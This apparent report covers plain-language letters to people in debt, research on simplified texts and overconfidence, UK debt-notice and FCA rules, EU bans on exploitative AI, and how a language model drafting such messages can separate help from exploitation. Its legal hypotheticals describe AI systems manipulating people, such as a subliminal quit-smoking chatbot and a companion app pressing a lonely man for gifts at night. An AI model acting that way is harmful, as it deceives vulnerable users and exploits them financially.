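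### Letters about an unclaimed tax credit

Some of the best evidence for simpler letters comes from the US tax authority, the IRS. It pays an earned income tax credit to people on low and moderate earnings, but about a quarter of those entitled to it do not claim it. Bhargava and Manoli (2015), in *Psychological Frictions and the Incomplete Take-Up of Social Benefits*, describe an experiment with 35,050 people in California who had filed a tax return for 2009, seemed to qualify for the credit and had not responded to a first reminder. To claim, they only had to sign a short worksheet and return it in a stamped envelope.

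The researchers randomly assigned people to different versions of a second reminder. The complex notice was almost the same as the first reminder, with dense text on two sides and a list of eligibility rules that the worksheet repeated. The simple notice had text on only one side, with larger type and a prominent headline. The complex worksheet asked extra questions about conditions that, according to the tax records, everyone in the experiment already met.

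| Mailing | Share who claimed |
|---|---|
| Complex notice and complex worksheet | 14% |
| Simple notice and simple worksheet | 23% |
| Simple mailing with the maximum credit in the headline | 31% |
| Simple mailing with an extra page of information | about 19% |
| Simple mailing with a headline saying that four in five people claim | about 19% |

Simplifying the mailing produced about 90 more claims for every 1,000 people. The average payment was $511, so those people gained about $46,000 in total.

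A higher response does not always mean better judgement, since more people signing for a loan may benefit only the lender. Here, though, nearly everyone who claimed was entitled to the money, and claiming took a few minutes. Bhargava and Manoli also showed versions of the mailing to 2,800 people in an online survey. Those who saw the complex notice were 18 percentage points less likely to answer a question about it correctly, and they said they had read it less carefully. So the simple notice seems to have worked at least partly because people understood it. Simplification also helped the lowest earners most.

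The headline about money is harder to assess. The IRS did not let the researchers print the exact amount each person could expect, so they printed a maximum, such as "up to $5,657" for some parents. Parents who claimed received $1,531 on average. In the online survey, people who saw a maximum of $3,043 expected about 2.7 times as much as people who saw no figure. Some of the extra claims may therefore have come from people who expected too much.

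Among parents, however, "up to $3,043" raised claims by 13 percentage points and "up to $5,657" by only 6, which suggests that false hopes were not the main reason claims rose. Many people on low incomes also underestimate what they are owed, so a large figure may partly correct a mistake. And a person who expected $3,000 and received $500 lost nothing by signing. "Up to" would be much worse in a loan advertisement, because a borrower who expects too much may sign up for years of payments.

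Adding information did not reliably help. The extra page explained how the credit worked and corrected common myths, but it lowered claims by about four points. Letters can also offer help instead of explanations. In a large experiment reported by the American Bar Foundation (2022), IRS letters about free tax preparation modestly increased the number of people who filed a return. Many of the new filers claimed the credit, although the letters were not about it.

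### Whether easy texts make readers overconfident

Lisa Scharrer, Rainer Bromme and their colleagues have studied a possible drawback of clear writing. *Accessible science reporting can foster overconfidence in readers* (Fradera, 2017) describes one of their experiments, with 73 German adults. Participants imagined that a friend with a health problem wanted to know whether a claim was true, such as that eating chillies lowers blood pressure. They then read real articles, two written for experts and two for the general public, from sources such as the tabloid *Bild*.

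After reading an article for the general public, participants agreed more with the claim and felt more confident that they understood the issue. They were also less likely to say they needed to consult an expert. The researchers think jargon reminds people that a subject is complicated, while an easy article can give them the impression that they have "a fairly complete picture".

A tabloid article uses easier words than one for doctors and may also leave out doubts and exceptions, so this experiment cannot show which difference made readers confident. In 2012, in experiments that better isolated the effect of wording, the group gave people medical arguments that either used technical terms or translated them into everyday language. The easy versions again made readers more confident and less keen to consult an expert.

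In *Information Easiness Affects Non-experts' Evaluation of Scientific Claims* (2021), Scharrer's group went on to test whether this also happens when people already have an opinion. Forty-three students who believed that humans are the main cause of climate change read easy and difficult texts about it. On a seven-point scale, their trust in their own judgement averaged 3.95 after easy texts and 3.28 after difficult ones, and their wish to consult an expert averaged 4.28 and 4.63 respectively. Easy wording made a difference only when the text agreed with what the students already believed.

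That last result could matter for debtors, although the study did not include any. A man who hopes to escape most of his debts may be like a student reading a text she agrees with. If so, he would be less inclined to check an easy-to-read advertisement that offers him a way out than an equally easy letter with bad news.

Warnings do not seem to remove the effect of simple language. Salzmann, Walther and Kaspar (2025), in *A new dimension of simplified science communication*, showed 179 people animated summaries of research. Viewers found the simpler summaries more credible and were more confident that they could evaluate the research, even if they had first watched a video meant to counteract this bias. Salzmann and colleagues also review earlier studies in which the effect persisted when researchers told readers that the subject was complex or that fact-checkers disputed the text. Easy wording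 therefore helps people spread false claims as well as true ones.

Still, these experiments are a weak reason to write difficult letters. The differences were moderate, and even after the students read easy texts, their wish to consult an expert was slightly above the middle of the scale. The researchers asked people what they would like to do, not whether they later saw an expert. One study that Salzmann and colleagues cite found that plain summaries made people more interested in reading the full research.

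The experiments also used questions that ordinary readers could not answer from a single page. A woman who gets a letter about a tax credit knows what she earns and how many children she has, so once she understands the rules, she has good reason to feel confident. She has less reason to feel confident after reading an easy-to-read leaflet on insolvency, because the right choice depends on options the leaflet may not mention. A more difficult leaflet might make her more cautious, but it would not help her contact an adviser.

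### Texts that language models simplify

Several recent studies have tested whether readers understand texts simplified by a language model. In the largest, Guidroz and colleagues at Google randomly assigned 4,563 people to read original or simplified texts and answer multiple-choice questions. The texts included biomedical articles, legal texts such as housing documents and contracts, and financial texts on subjects such as tax. Readers of the simplified texts answered 48.2% of questions correctly, compared with 44.3% for readers of the originals. The gain was 14.6 percentage points for biomedical articles, 5.5 for financial texts and 3.5 for legal texts.

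People who read the simplified versions still got more than half of the questions wrong, but they were more confident in their answers and found the task easier than people who read the originals, even in subjects where they had learned little more. Guidroz and colleagues conclude that confidence is a poor proxy for comprehension. The participants were paid to take a survey and had no personal need for the information, so people reading about their own lease might do better.

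Simplification seems to help more with medical reports, probably because doctors write them for other doctors. In *Improving patient communication and understanding of medical reports through text simplification*, Stephan, Schumacher and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 576 people to read an original report or one that ChatGPT had simplified. People who read the simplified version of an MRI report answered 80.3% of the questions correctly, compared with 53.7% for those who read the original. The researchers had first checked ten simplified versions of each report against a list of its medical content and found nothing missing. Without such a check, a clinic can't be sure that the simplified text it sends patients is complete.

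Language models do not necessarily write more clearly than people who are trying to be clear. In *Are LLM-generated plain language summaries truly understandable?*, Guo, Sohn and colleagues (2025) had 150 online workers read plain summaries of medical research, some written by people and some by language models. The workers rated the two kinds about equally, and the models' summaries scored better on readability formulas, but the workers answered more questions correctly after reading the human ones. When the researchers told a model to concentrate on simplicity, its summaries got the lowest ratings for simplicity.

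In this study, people who rated a summary highly also tended to understand it better. Ratings for accuracy and useful background information best predicted comprehension, and ratings for simplicity were the weakest predictor. An editor may therefore help readers more by adding a sentence of explanation than by shortening the text.

Newer models may do better, especially if readers can ask questions. In *ReLay* (Chan, Han and colleagues, 2026), 50 people read three summaries by experts, then three that a model had personalised after each reader asked it at least three questions. Readers understood the personalised summaries better, but they all read the experts' summaries first, and asking questions may itself have taught them something. Chan and colleagues also found that personalisation can increase the risk that a model invents facts or reinforces a reader's existing biases. If someone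 in debt asks only how to clear it quickly, a personalised summary might leave out slower, cheaper options.

Studies that measure only satisfaction cannot show whether plain language helps people judge for themselves. In *Large Language Model–Based Simplification of Digital Therapeutics Explanations*, Seo, Yook and colleagues (2026) gave 500 smokers either a manufacturer's description of a treatment app or a simplified version. Smokers who read the simplified version reported a larger gain in understanding, but nobody tested what they had learned, so the gain could be real or could be the false confidence that worries Scharrer.

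### How money worries may affect decisions

Debt can make a letter harder to understand by occupying the reader's mind. Mani, Mullainathan and colleagues (2013) asked shoppers in New Jersey to imagine that their car needed a repair, then tested their reasoning and attention. Poorer and richer shoppers did about equally well when the repair cost $150, but the poorer ones did worse when it cost $1,500. The researchers also found that Indian sugar cane farmers scored higher after the harvest, when they had money, than before it. Their explanation is that money worries use up attention that people need for other decisions.

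Later results have been mixed. Camerer and colleagues (2018) repeated a laboratory experiment in which players given fewer turns in a word game had seemed to become mentally tired, but they did not find the effect. Carvalho, Meier and Wang (2016) tested low-income Americans shortly before or after payday and found no difference in how they did on thinking tasks, although those tested before payday were keener to have money sooner. O'Donnell and colleagues (2021) repeated 20 studies on the psychology of scarcity, with some clear successes and some clear failures.

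One of the stronger positive findings comes from a real workplace. Kaur and colleagues paid some Indian pieceworkers part of their wages early, without changing the total. Those workers, particularly the poorer ones, then produced more and made fewer careless mistakes.

It seems plausible that acute money worries distract some people, but the evidence does not justify treating everyone in debt as unable to decide. A lender can put the deadline, the amount and the phone number where a distracted person will see them, without inconveniencing attentive readers. If it instead times its offers for the days before payday because people are then more impatient for cash, it is relying on that impatience.

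### Less frightening default notices

British law used to require letters that were especially hard for a worried person to read. Before ending a credit agreement over missed payments, a lender usually has to send the borrower a default notice, which is meant to give fair warning. According to HM Treasury's *New debt letters rules will support people in problem debt* (2020), much of the notice's format and content had not changed in nearly 40 years, and its legal terms and long passages in capital letters made it hard to understand.

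The charity Money and Mental Health campaigned against these letters under the name "Stop the Debt Threats". It pointed out that the law forced lenders to send intimidating letters even if they didn't want to. The charity had estimated that more than 100,000 people in problem debt attempt suicide each year. That figure is a good reason not to frighten people unnecessarily, though it does not show how many of them the letters affected.

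In October 2020, the government announced new rules for debt notices that require lenders to explain jargon and ban passages in block capitals. The old notices advised people to consult a solicitor or trading standards officers, while the new ones direct them to free debt advice, according to SMK's *Best Consumer Campaign*. The rules came into force on 2 December 2020, and firms had until 2 June 2021 to comply.

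The law firm Hogan Lovells notes in *six months to make changes to cca enforcement default and termination notices* that the changes were not meant to alter the notices' underlying message. A borrower who ignores the letter can still end up in court, and she needs to know that. The new notices are better because they remove wording that frightened her without informing her, while keeping the warning that gave her a reason to act. The new advice is also more useful, since few people who cannot pay a credit card bill can afford a solicitor.

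The government changed the notices for all lenders, so there is no comparison group of borrowers who kept getting the old ones. A randomized trial, like the one with the tax-credit letters, could have shown whether the new wording led more borrowers to call an adviser or only made them less anxious, which would leave them no better off if they ignored the letter.

Alpin (2020) welcomed the changes on the charity's behalf in *We stopped the most distressing Debt Threats!*, but the charity relaunched the campaign when the cost of living later rose. In 2025 the Treasury consulted on replacing many of the information rules in the Consumer Credit Act, the law behind these notices, with rules from the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA). This could make it easier to update the wording of letters.

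### What the FCA expects of firms

The FCA published its current guidance on vulnerable customers in February 2021 and decided in 2025 not to change it. The guidance defines vulnerable customers as people whose circumstances make them especially susceptible to harm, particularly when a firm does not take appropriate care. It lists four main causes: poor health, life events such as bereavement, low resilience to financial or emotional shocks, and low capability, such as poor literacy. Like Brenkert's categories, these combine special needs with reduced capacity.

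The FCA's Consumer Duty applies to retail customers whether or not they are vulnerable. It came into force in July 2023 for products that firms still sold, and a year later for those they no longer sold. Firms must act to deliver good outcomes, including by offering fair value and communicating clearly. Their messages must equip customers to make effective, timely and properly informed decisions, and firms should test important messages where appropriate.

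This is close to Palmer and Hedberg's idea of one standard that demands more care with some audiences. But the Duty also covers value, so a lender could not defend a bad loan just by explaining it well. How much the Duty helps will depend partly on how firms test their messages. If a lender asks customers only whether a letter was clear, it could easily approve one that leaves them confident but wrong, as many of Guidroz and colleagues' participants were.

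### Debt packagers and imitation charities

A clear message cannot make up for an adviser who profits from bad advice. Debt packagers are firms that advise people on their debts and refer them to companies that arrange formal solutions, such as individual voluntary arrangements (IVAs). Those companies used to pay for the referrals. The FCA found that some packagers appeared to have manipulated customers' income and spending details to make them qualify for an IVA, and had used persuasive language without fully explaining the risks. It banned the referral fees, and existing packagers had to comply from 2 October 2023.

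Suppose a woman in England rents her home, owns almost nothing, owes £9,000 and has £40 a month to spare. An IVA might cost her £40 a month for five years, or £2,400. She may also qualify for a debt relief order, which has had no application fee since 2024 and usually clears the debts it covers after a year. The fees were a problem because a packager that earned its money from IVAs would have lost its fee by telling her about the order. Its website could truthfully advertise "one affordable monthly payment" in plain language without mentioning the order.

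The ban covers firms that give debt advice, but a website that only collects and sells people's details may fall outside it. The lookalike advertisement above the debt charity's page belonged to this kind of business. The Advertising Standards Authority, which oversees British advertising, has ruled against search advertisements that falsely suggested a connection with StepChange. It can tell advertisers to withdraw an advertisement but cannot fine them. By the time it rules, many people may already have given away their phone numbers.

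Regulators now put advice to seek free help in default notices, and these advertisements exploit that advice. A notice with a charity's exact web address and phone number would protect a borrower better than one that only tells her to look for debt advice.

### What a fair simplified message must keep

A fair way to choose what to cut from a message is to ask whether knowing it would change any reader's decision. The IRS could drop its extra questions because everyone in the experiment already met the conditions, so no one's decision depended on the questions. The lender who offered £300 for thirty payments of £20 could not fairly leave out the £600 total, because some borrowers would refuse the loan if they noticed the total. The restored-capacity test gives the same result.

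For most financial decisions, this means four facts have to stay. The reader needs to know the total *cost*, because an instalment can look small even when the whole debt is not, and the main *risk*, such as losing her home or ending up in court. She also needs at least the most important *alternatives*, since she cannot judge whether an IVA is a good choice without knowing about debt relief orders. Finally, she needs to know *who gets paid* if she agrees, because she will often have to rely on advice she cannot check.

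A company that arranges IVAs could include all four in a short message to the woman who owes £9,000:

> An IVA would cost you £40 a month for five years, £2,400 in total. If you miss payments, the IVA could fail, and you could owe the rest of your debts again. You may be able to get a debt relief order instead, which is free and usually clears debts after a year. We only earn money if you choose the IVA. A debt charity can compare the two for you for free.

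The company would probably lose this customer by sending the message, which explains why such companies seldom volunteer it. Even after learning that the company earns money from IVAs, the woman does not know how far to distrust its advice, so banning a harmful fee protects her better than disclosing it. Some decisions also need more than four facts, though the tax-credit experiment suggests that each extra page may lose readers.

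## How European law separates support from exploitation

A company that earns money only from IVAs has little reason to mention debt relief orders, and may do so only if a law requires it. The European Union has two laws that deal directly with messages to vulnerable people. The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 covers almost anything a business does to sell to consumers, including a message written for one person. The AI Act of 2024 can also apply to public bodies and charities, but only where an AI system is involved.

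### The average consumer and the vulnerable group

The Directive bans misleading and aggressive practices, and it has a general rule against practices that fall short of professional diligence. When courts apply these rules, they consider by default how a practice would affect the average consumer, who is "reasonably well informed and reasonably observant and circumspect". They generally expect this person to read the information supplied, choose rationally and treat advertising with some scepticism (Strycharz and Duivenvoorde, 2021, *The exploitation of vulnerability through personalised marketing communication*). A practice that would not distort this person's decision is usually lawful, even if it misleads many real customers.

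The first exception applies when a business aims a practice at a particular group. The court then considers an average member of that group, such as an average child if the advertisement runs just before a children's programme. The FTC has much the same rule in the United States. The second exception, Article 5(3) of the Directive, goes further by also protecting vulnerable people whom the business affected without targeting. They must belong to a clearly identifiable group that is particularly vulnerable because of "mental or physical infirmity, age or credulity", and the business must have been able to foresee the problem.

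Article 5(3) could help the 20,000 people with dementia who misunderstand a leaflet sent to a million homes. A careless firm might escape liability under the FTC's approach, but a European court could ask how the average person with dementia would read the leaflet. The firm could argue that it had not foreseen the misunderstanding, but that would be hard to believe if it had tested the leaflet on older readers.

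It is less clear whether Article 5(3) protects a woman who reads with difficulty, since poor literacy is not on its list. Strycharz and Duivenvoorde think the article probably covers other sources of vulnerability, as long as a whole group shares them.

The average consumer also gets more protection than the definition suggests. In *Trento Sviluppo* (2013), the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that even accurate information may mislead if its presentation distorts the consumer's decision. A lender therefore cannot defend small grey type just by showing that the total is correct. In *Compass Banca* (2024), the Court accepted that cognitive biases may impair an average consumer's decisions. Strycharz and Duivenvoorde had proposed a similar change three years earlier. As courts become more realistic about ordinary people, vulnerable people will need a separate standard less often,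 as Palmer and Hedberg would hope.

### When pressure becomes unlawful

The Directive's ban on aggressive practices covers harassment, coercion and undue influence, so it may help a debtor who gives in on the fifth phone call. Undue influence means exploiting a position of power to pressure someone in a way that significantly limits their ability to make an informed decision. A court should take into account whether the business knowingly exploited a misfortune serious enough to impair the customer's judgement.

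This sounds like Brenkert's view, but the law requires pressure as well as the use of someone's misfortune. Strycharz and Duivenvoorde describe a taxi company that knows a customer's phone is about to run out of battery. They think charging her more would probably not count as aggressive, but a pop-up telling her to book immediately because her battery is low might. Similarly, a company could probably advertise a book on better sleep to someone awake at three in the morning, but might break the law by showing the ad repeatedly through the night.

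The rule limits how a seller may get a customer to agree, but it does not set a fair price, so it does little for the stranded motorist who calmly agrees to overpay for a tyre.

### The conditions in Article 5(1)(b) of the AI Act

Article 5(1)(b) of the EU AI Act bans AI systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities "due to their age, disability or a specific social or economic situation". The ban applies only if the system also has the aim or effect of materially distorting their behaviour, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm to them or someone else. It covers companies that supply such a system as well as those that use it.

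The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) is the main source on what the conditions mean. The Commission published a draft in February 2025, which contains the examples discussed here, and BioDiritto's *Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) dates the formal adoption to July. The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

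The ban applies only if a person's vulnerability results from a listed characteristic, such as age or a "specific social or economic situation". Age covers everyone under 18, and older people whose mental capacities have declined. A social or economic situation includes extreme poverty and may include temporary unemployment, heavy debt or being a migrant. The Commission says the ban doesn't cover a company that targets people by phone model, even though the model may be loosely related to income. Targeting by postcode can be covered, because a postcode can be a close enough proxy for poverty.

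The system must also exploit the vulnerability, which the Commission understands as making harmful use of it. An app that blind people cannot use is inaccessible but does not exploit them. A system that accidentally disadvantages poor people does not necessarily exploit them either. But if the company knows that its system unlawfully discriminates against them and is likely to do them serious harm, it cannot simply leave the system running.

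The system must cause *material distortion*, meaning that it substantially influences what people do, but nobody has to intend this. For example, a lender could not excuse a misleading letter by saying that its software tested twenty layouts and kept the most profitable one.

Significant harm can be physical, psychological, financial or economic. The Commission would consider how severe and lasting the harm is, how many people it affects and how vulnerable they are. The firm that makes the evening blanket calls would probably not break this rule if it used AI to choose when to ring, because its customers come to no harm.

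The loan is harder to judge. Suppose an AI system finds 50,000 borrowers in the same position as the woman who needs her car, and each of them pays €220 more than the competitive price. Together they lose €11 million. The Commission says the number of victims matters, but the effect on each person must also be significant, so a large total is not enough. It accepts that a loss most people could absorb may count as serious for someone vulnerable, and €220 may well be significant for a borrower who has to skip meals.

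Breaking the ban can cost a company €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The Commission gives the size of the fines as one reason to interpret the ban narrowly. *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, an analysis by the Future of Privacy Forum, also concludes that the threshold for the ban is high and partly subjective.

### How the ban on manipulation differs

Article 5(1)(a) bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour, whoever the audience is. The ban again applies only if significant harm results or is reasonably likely. The technique must also appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, leading them to a decision they would not otherwise have made. Article 5(1)(b) does not mention this impairment.

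| | Directive, Article 5(3) | AI Act, Article 5(1)(a) | AI Act, Article 5(1)(b) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom it protects | Identifiable groups of vulnerable consumers | Anyone | People vulnerable through age, disability or a social or economic situation |
| What the sender does | Misleads, pressures or otherwise treats them unfairly | Uses a subliminal, manipulative or deceptive technique | Exploits the vulnerability |
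| Effect on the decision | Likely to distort a consumer's decision | Impairs informed choice and changes the decision | Materially distorts behaviour |
| Significant harm needed | No | Yes | Yes |

If both bans could apply, the Commission looks for the main feature of the case. Flashing images too quickly for shoppers to notice belongs under (a), because it could work on anyone. Selling insurance to older people by exploiting their reduced mental capacity belongs under (b).

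The Commission says the wording differs because the people covered by (b) already have a reduced capacity to make informed decisions. This explanation is convincing for a seven-year-old but much less so for a poor adult, such as the borrower who needs her car and fully understands what her loan costs.

It is unclear whether (b) protects her. Since it does not require impaired judgement, it could cover a bad bargain that she understands. But the Commission says that "material distortion" has the same meaning in both bans, and explains it partly in terms of impaired decisions. If a court followed that explanation closely, the lack of an impaired-judgement requirement in (b) would make little difference, and she would have to rely on other laws about credit.

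### Using hardship to sell loans and to protect customers

The Commission gives examples of an unacceptable and an acceptable use of the same kind of information. In the first, an algorithm targets people in poor postcodes who are in serious financial trouble with advertisements for predatory financial products. This exploits the possibility that they will respond out of despair, and it causes them significant financial harm. In the second, a bank's AI system considers a customer's age or economic situation when offering mortgages and loans. The Commission does not consider this exploitation if the bank obeys the relevant laws, designs the system to protect and support vulnerable customers, and actually benefits them.

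A bank could satisfy these conditions by noticing that a customer has missed two payments and offering to reduce the next three. The predatory lender might use the same missed payments to decide when to advertise. The two differ in their aims and in the likely effect on the customer, so the interests view explains the contrast best. In the lender's case, the Commission also mentions the customer's despair, which is closer to the weakness view. But a debt charity could advertise free advice to the same desperate people without breaking the ban, provided this caused no significant harm.

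The examples are less useful for a product that helps some vulnerable customers and harms others, like the overdraft that saves most students a little but leaves one in ten with a costly debt. Suppose a bank used AI to offer that overdraft to unemployed people. The Commission suggests considering the average member of a targeted group, which could overlook the minority who are harmed. But it allows authorities to consider particular individuals if a message is highly personalised or affects specific vulnerable groups. The bank could avoid much of the problem by using its data to leave out customers likely to fall into long-term debt.

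### The quit-smoking chatbot

The Commission also describes a therapeutic chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to steer people towards healthier habits, such as giving up smoking. Subliminal techniques influence people without their awareness, for example by playing words too quietly to notice. People who quit may feel uncomfortable and stressed for a while, but the Commission thinks the long-term benefit to their health outweighs this. Since the chatbot is unlikely to cause significant harm, the AI Act does not ban it.

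This is surprising because elsewhere in the guidelines the Commission ties legitimate persuasion to transparency. It says persuasion gives people relevant and accurate information and helps them evaluate it, while manipulation is usually covert. It does not consider a program that teaches languages by subliminal techniques manipulative if the program is open about them and users freely agree. It also expects explicit consent when therapists use such techniques in psychological treatment. The Commission does not mention consent in the chatbot example. It says only that there are "no hidden attempts to influence decision-making beyond promoting healthy habits", which seems to imply that the promotion of healthy habits is hidden.

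The two positions are legally compatible. An AI system can fall outside the bans because it persuades people openly or because it is unlikely to cause them significant harm. The Commission lists the chatbot under the second reason and does not call it lawful persuasion. If a company sold the chatbot to consumers, the Directive would still apply, and the Directive does not require significant harm.

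The example nevertheless shows how much weight the AI Act gives to the interests criterion. A cigarette company that used the same inaudible words to steer smokers to a low-tar brand would probably break the law, because it would be encouraging them to keep damaging their health.

The chatbot does badly on the weakness criterion because it works by influencing people in a way they cannot notice, and so cannot weigh. On the restored-capacity test, we would ask whether smokers who fully understood the chatbot would still use it. Many probably would, just as many use nicotine patches. But their likely agreement is a weak excuse for not asking them first, since asking would have been easy and the chatbot would then be helping them carry out their own decision.

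Whether the chatbot meets the honesty criterion depends on how much honesty requires. Every sentence it displays could be true, but a smoker who thinks he is only getting advice has a false belief about what the chatbot is doing to him. If accuracy depends on what the audience believes, the chatbot has misled him.

A chatbot could even repeat the nurse's lie about the clear scan. It would be using a deceptive technique to change the smoker's decision, but if he quit, it would be hard to show significant harm unless the fright made him ill. The Commission says the bans are meant to protect people's autonomy as well as their well-being, but its main types of harm are physical, psychological, financial and economic, with no separate type for losing the chance to decide for oneself.

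This approach is defensible, since a ban with such large fines should perhaps cover only serious harm and leave the rest to milder laws. But it means that a health service cannot tell whether its chatbot is acceptable just by checking that the AI Act permits it.

### Loneliness and digital vulnerability

The Commission says Article 5(1)(b) does not cover loneliness, because anyone can be lonely and it is not a specific social or economic situation. Yet a divorced man of 45 who talks to a companion app every night may be easier to exploit than a pensioner with many friends. The Commission's reasoning would also seem to exclude grief, although the FCA's guidance for British firms counts bereavement as a cause of vulnerability.

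Suppose the app detects that the man is saddest at two in the morning and sends him messages at that hour asking for virtual gifts, until he has spent €6,000. The authorities could still use Article 5(1)(a), and the Commission warns of companion apps that make people emotionally dependent. But the authorities would have to show that the app used a manipulative or deceptive technique and appreciably impaired his ability to decide. If he were 85 and his mental capacities had declined, they could use (b) instead. The Commission mentions that exploiters can use the isolation of many older people. Loneliness can therefore strengthen the case for protecting an older man under (b), but it does not make (b) apply to a younger man.

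Helberger and colleagues (2021), in a position paper for the European consumer organisation BEUC, argue that digital vulnerability can affect anyone. They are concerned about the imbalance of power between companies and consumers in digital markets. A company may know when a customer is tired, what she has just searched for and which offers she found hard to refuse, while she knows very little about the company. On this view, everyone should be protected from companies that exploit loneliness, because anyone can be lonely. The Commission gives the same fact as a reason to leave loneliness out of (b).

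Strycharz and Duivenvoorde describe how vulnerability can depend on the moment. A marketing firm found that women felt less attractive on Mondays, especially in the morning, and recommended advertising beauty products then. A woman who is susceptible to such an ad on Monday may ignore it on Thursday, so assigning her to a permanently vulnerable group makes little sense.

Personalised marketing also makes group standards hard to enforce. A company's software can test different versions of a message on different people and find which works best on each customer. Nobody at the company has to know which weakness made that version effective. An authority would then struggle to identify a vulnerable group, or to prove that the company should have foreseen the effect on it. The Dutch consumer authority considers that one customer can be a target group, but Strycharz and Duivenvoorde doubt that this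 fits the Directive's wording.

They suggest banning personalised marketing designed to exploit anyone's vulnerabilities. Authorities could apply this ban without deciding how an average consumer or group member would react. They would also require companies to disclose whom each message targeted and on what basis. They do not want to ban all personalisation, because it can also benefit consumers.

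If anyone can be vulnerable and a company owes special care to everyone, it may have no reason to take more care with a confused child than with a tired lawyer. The ban that Strycharz and Duivenvoorde propose would avoid this problem if it were added to the existing protection for groups. It would also spare people the insult of being labelled weak, since an authority would examine the company's conduct instead of judging its customers.

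### Enforcement and the proposed Digital Fairness Act

Articles 5(1)(a) and (b) have applied since 2 February 2025, and national authorities are mainly responsible for enforcing them. The major changes to the AI Act in 2026 concerned other provisions. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission gained powers on 2 August to evaluate AI models, restrict access to them and fine their providers. Jarovsky (2026) reports in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* that bans took effect on 2 December on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. These add to Article 5's bans on manipulation and exploitation but do not settle what counts as significant harm to a borrower or a lonely man.

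A bigger change may come in consumer law. On 11 November 2026, the Commission proposed a Digital Fairness Act that would replace the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) explains that the Act would keep most of the Directive's substance but apply directly in every member state. The Commission could then enforce some of the rules itself, with fines of up to 6% of a company's worldwide turnover.

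The proposal would also reword Article 5(3). The new list includes "any specific misfortune or circumstance of such gravity as to impair the consumer's judgment" alongside disability, age and credulity. In *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) welcome the recognition that personal circumstances can make someone vulnerable. The new wording could protect a widower choosing a coffin, and perhaps a man whose loneliness is severe enough to affect his judgement. It would probably not protect someone who feels unattractive on a Monday. The new wording also follows the weakness view more closely than the current wording, because it refers to impaired judgement, not just group membership.

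The proposal does less about personalised advertising than many people expected. The European Parliament's page *Digital Fairness Act*, written before the proposal came out, anticipated action on unfair personalisation, especially where companies exploit vulnerabilities. According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, the Commission's impact assessment had favoured a general ban on personalised advertisements that exploit vulnerabilities, but the proposal omits this ban. Instead, the proposal would stop businesses from using profiles to target advertisements at people they know to be minors, and from basing such targeting on especially sensitive data, such as health data.

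This rule depends on the type of data and the person's age, so it does not separate support from exploitation. A firm that sells nicotine patches could not use health data to find people with smoking-related illnesses, even if its patches would help them. A predatory lender that complied with the other rules could still use an adult's missed payments to find her, because financial records are not classed as sensitive.

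The proposal would also ban some personalised prices that are likely to harm minors or vulnerable people, but only if the business knows "with reasonable certainty" that the customer is one of them. Businesses would not have to process extra personal data to find out. That protects privacy, since a shop should not have to investigate its customers' health before quoting a price. But a company whose software charges desperate people more without labelling them as desperate could say that it did not know they were vulnerable. That excuse would be weaker under Ferguson's account of exploitation, which includes what a person ought to believe.

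The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, have not yet taken positions on the proposal. If they adopted it as it stands, the new rules would apply twelve months after the law entered into force.

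## How a language model can tell the two apart when asked to write the message

A lender knows what its loan costs, even if it does not know which borrowers are desperate. A language model drafting the lender's letter may have neither piece of information. It has the request, plus whatever else the user or the app provides. The request usually describes the audience and tone but often omits who the sender really is, what the product costs and where the message will appear. A model with web access could look up the lender's prices, but only if the user has named the lender.

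A human copywriter can face the same problem, but she usually meets her client, and she may later see her advertisement above a debt charity's search result and realise what she has helped to do. A model may write the text and never learn anything more about it.

### Two requests about debt

Suppose a user sends a model this invented request:

> Write a text message to people who have missed at least two bill payments. Many feel ashamed and have stopped opening their post. Use short words and a warm tone. Tell them we won't judge them and that one call today can ease the pressure. We offer free debt advice.

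A second user sends the same request with a different last sentence:

> We offer loans that clear overdue bills.

The second user does not mention that a borrower typically takes out £1,000 and repays £80 a month for two years, a total of £1,920. Many of the people she already owes would have accepted smaller payments at no extra charge if she had asked, so she gets very little for the £920 in interest.

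Everything the requests have in common could help a person in debt. Short words suit a tired reader, and someone who is ashamed may call only if she expects kindness. A filter that looked for words such as "ashamed" would treat the requests alike.

Judging by the last sentence would be better but still unreliable. The "free debt advice" might come from a lead generator that sells callers' details. The loan might come from a credit union, a member-owned lender, at £46 a month. That borrower would repay £1,104, which could be well worth it if she would otherwise lose her electricity supply.

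The following details would change the verdict on either request:

| Detail | Suggests help | Suggests exploitation |
|---|---|---|
| Total cost to the reader | Nothing, or £104 in interest | £920 in interest |
| Who earns money | A charity that relies on grants | A firm that sells callers' details |
| When the reader learns the cost | In the message | After she has given her bank details |
| Where the message appears | In a text under the sender's own name | Above a charity's search result, under a similar name |
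| When it arrives | On a weekday morning, when advisers are free | Minutes after another lender has turned her down |

Timing is the weakest of these clues, because a charity might also want to reach someone just after a lender has rejected her. The source of the sender's income and the cost are stronger clues, because they show what the sender gains if the reader misunderstands.

The request sometimes contains a clue. A model cannot measure how readers would respond with their capacity restored, but it can apply the restored-capacity test to each instruction. A sender who wants every reader to understand the offer perfectly could still ask for short words. But "Don't mention the total until they call" makes sense mainly if the sender expects some readers to refuse once they see the total. The test can miss a careful exploiter, who would leave that instruction out and delete the total himself.

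### The most useful question to ask

A model that lacks these details can ask for them, but some questions would do little to help it tell the two apart. If it asks who the sender is, the lead generator can truthfully answer that it is a debt help service. If it asks whether the sender means to exploit anyone, everyone will answer no, including a lender who believes his loans help people.

A better question is how much people who respond will pay in total, and who earns money from their response. The charity would answer that callers pay nothing and nobody profits. An honest lead generator would have to mention the companies that buy callers' details, and the two lenders would have to give totals of £1,104 and £1,920.

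Any good copywriter would also ask this question, because the answer belongs in the message. Asking it doesn't accuse anyone, and a charity can answer in a few words.

A dishonest lender could falsely tell the model that the total is £1,104, and the model would put that figure in the draft. The lender would then have to send a false statement that a customer or regulator could check, or remove the line and send a message that the model did not write. A determined swindler would do one or the other, but a careless firm might leave the true total in.

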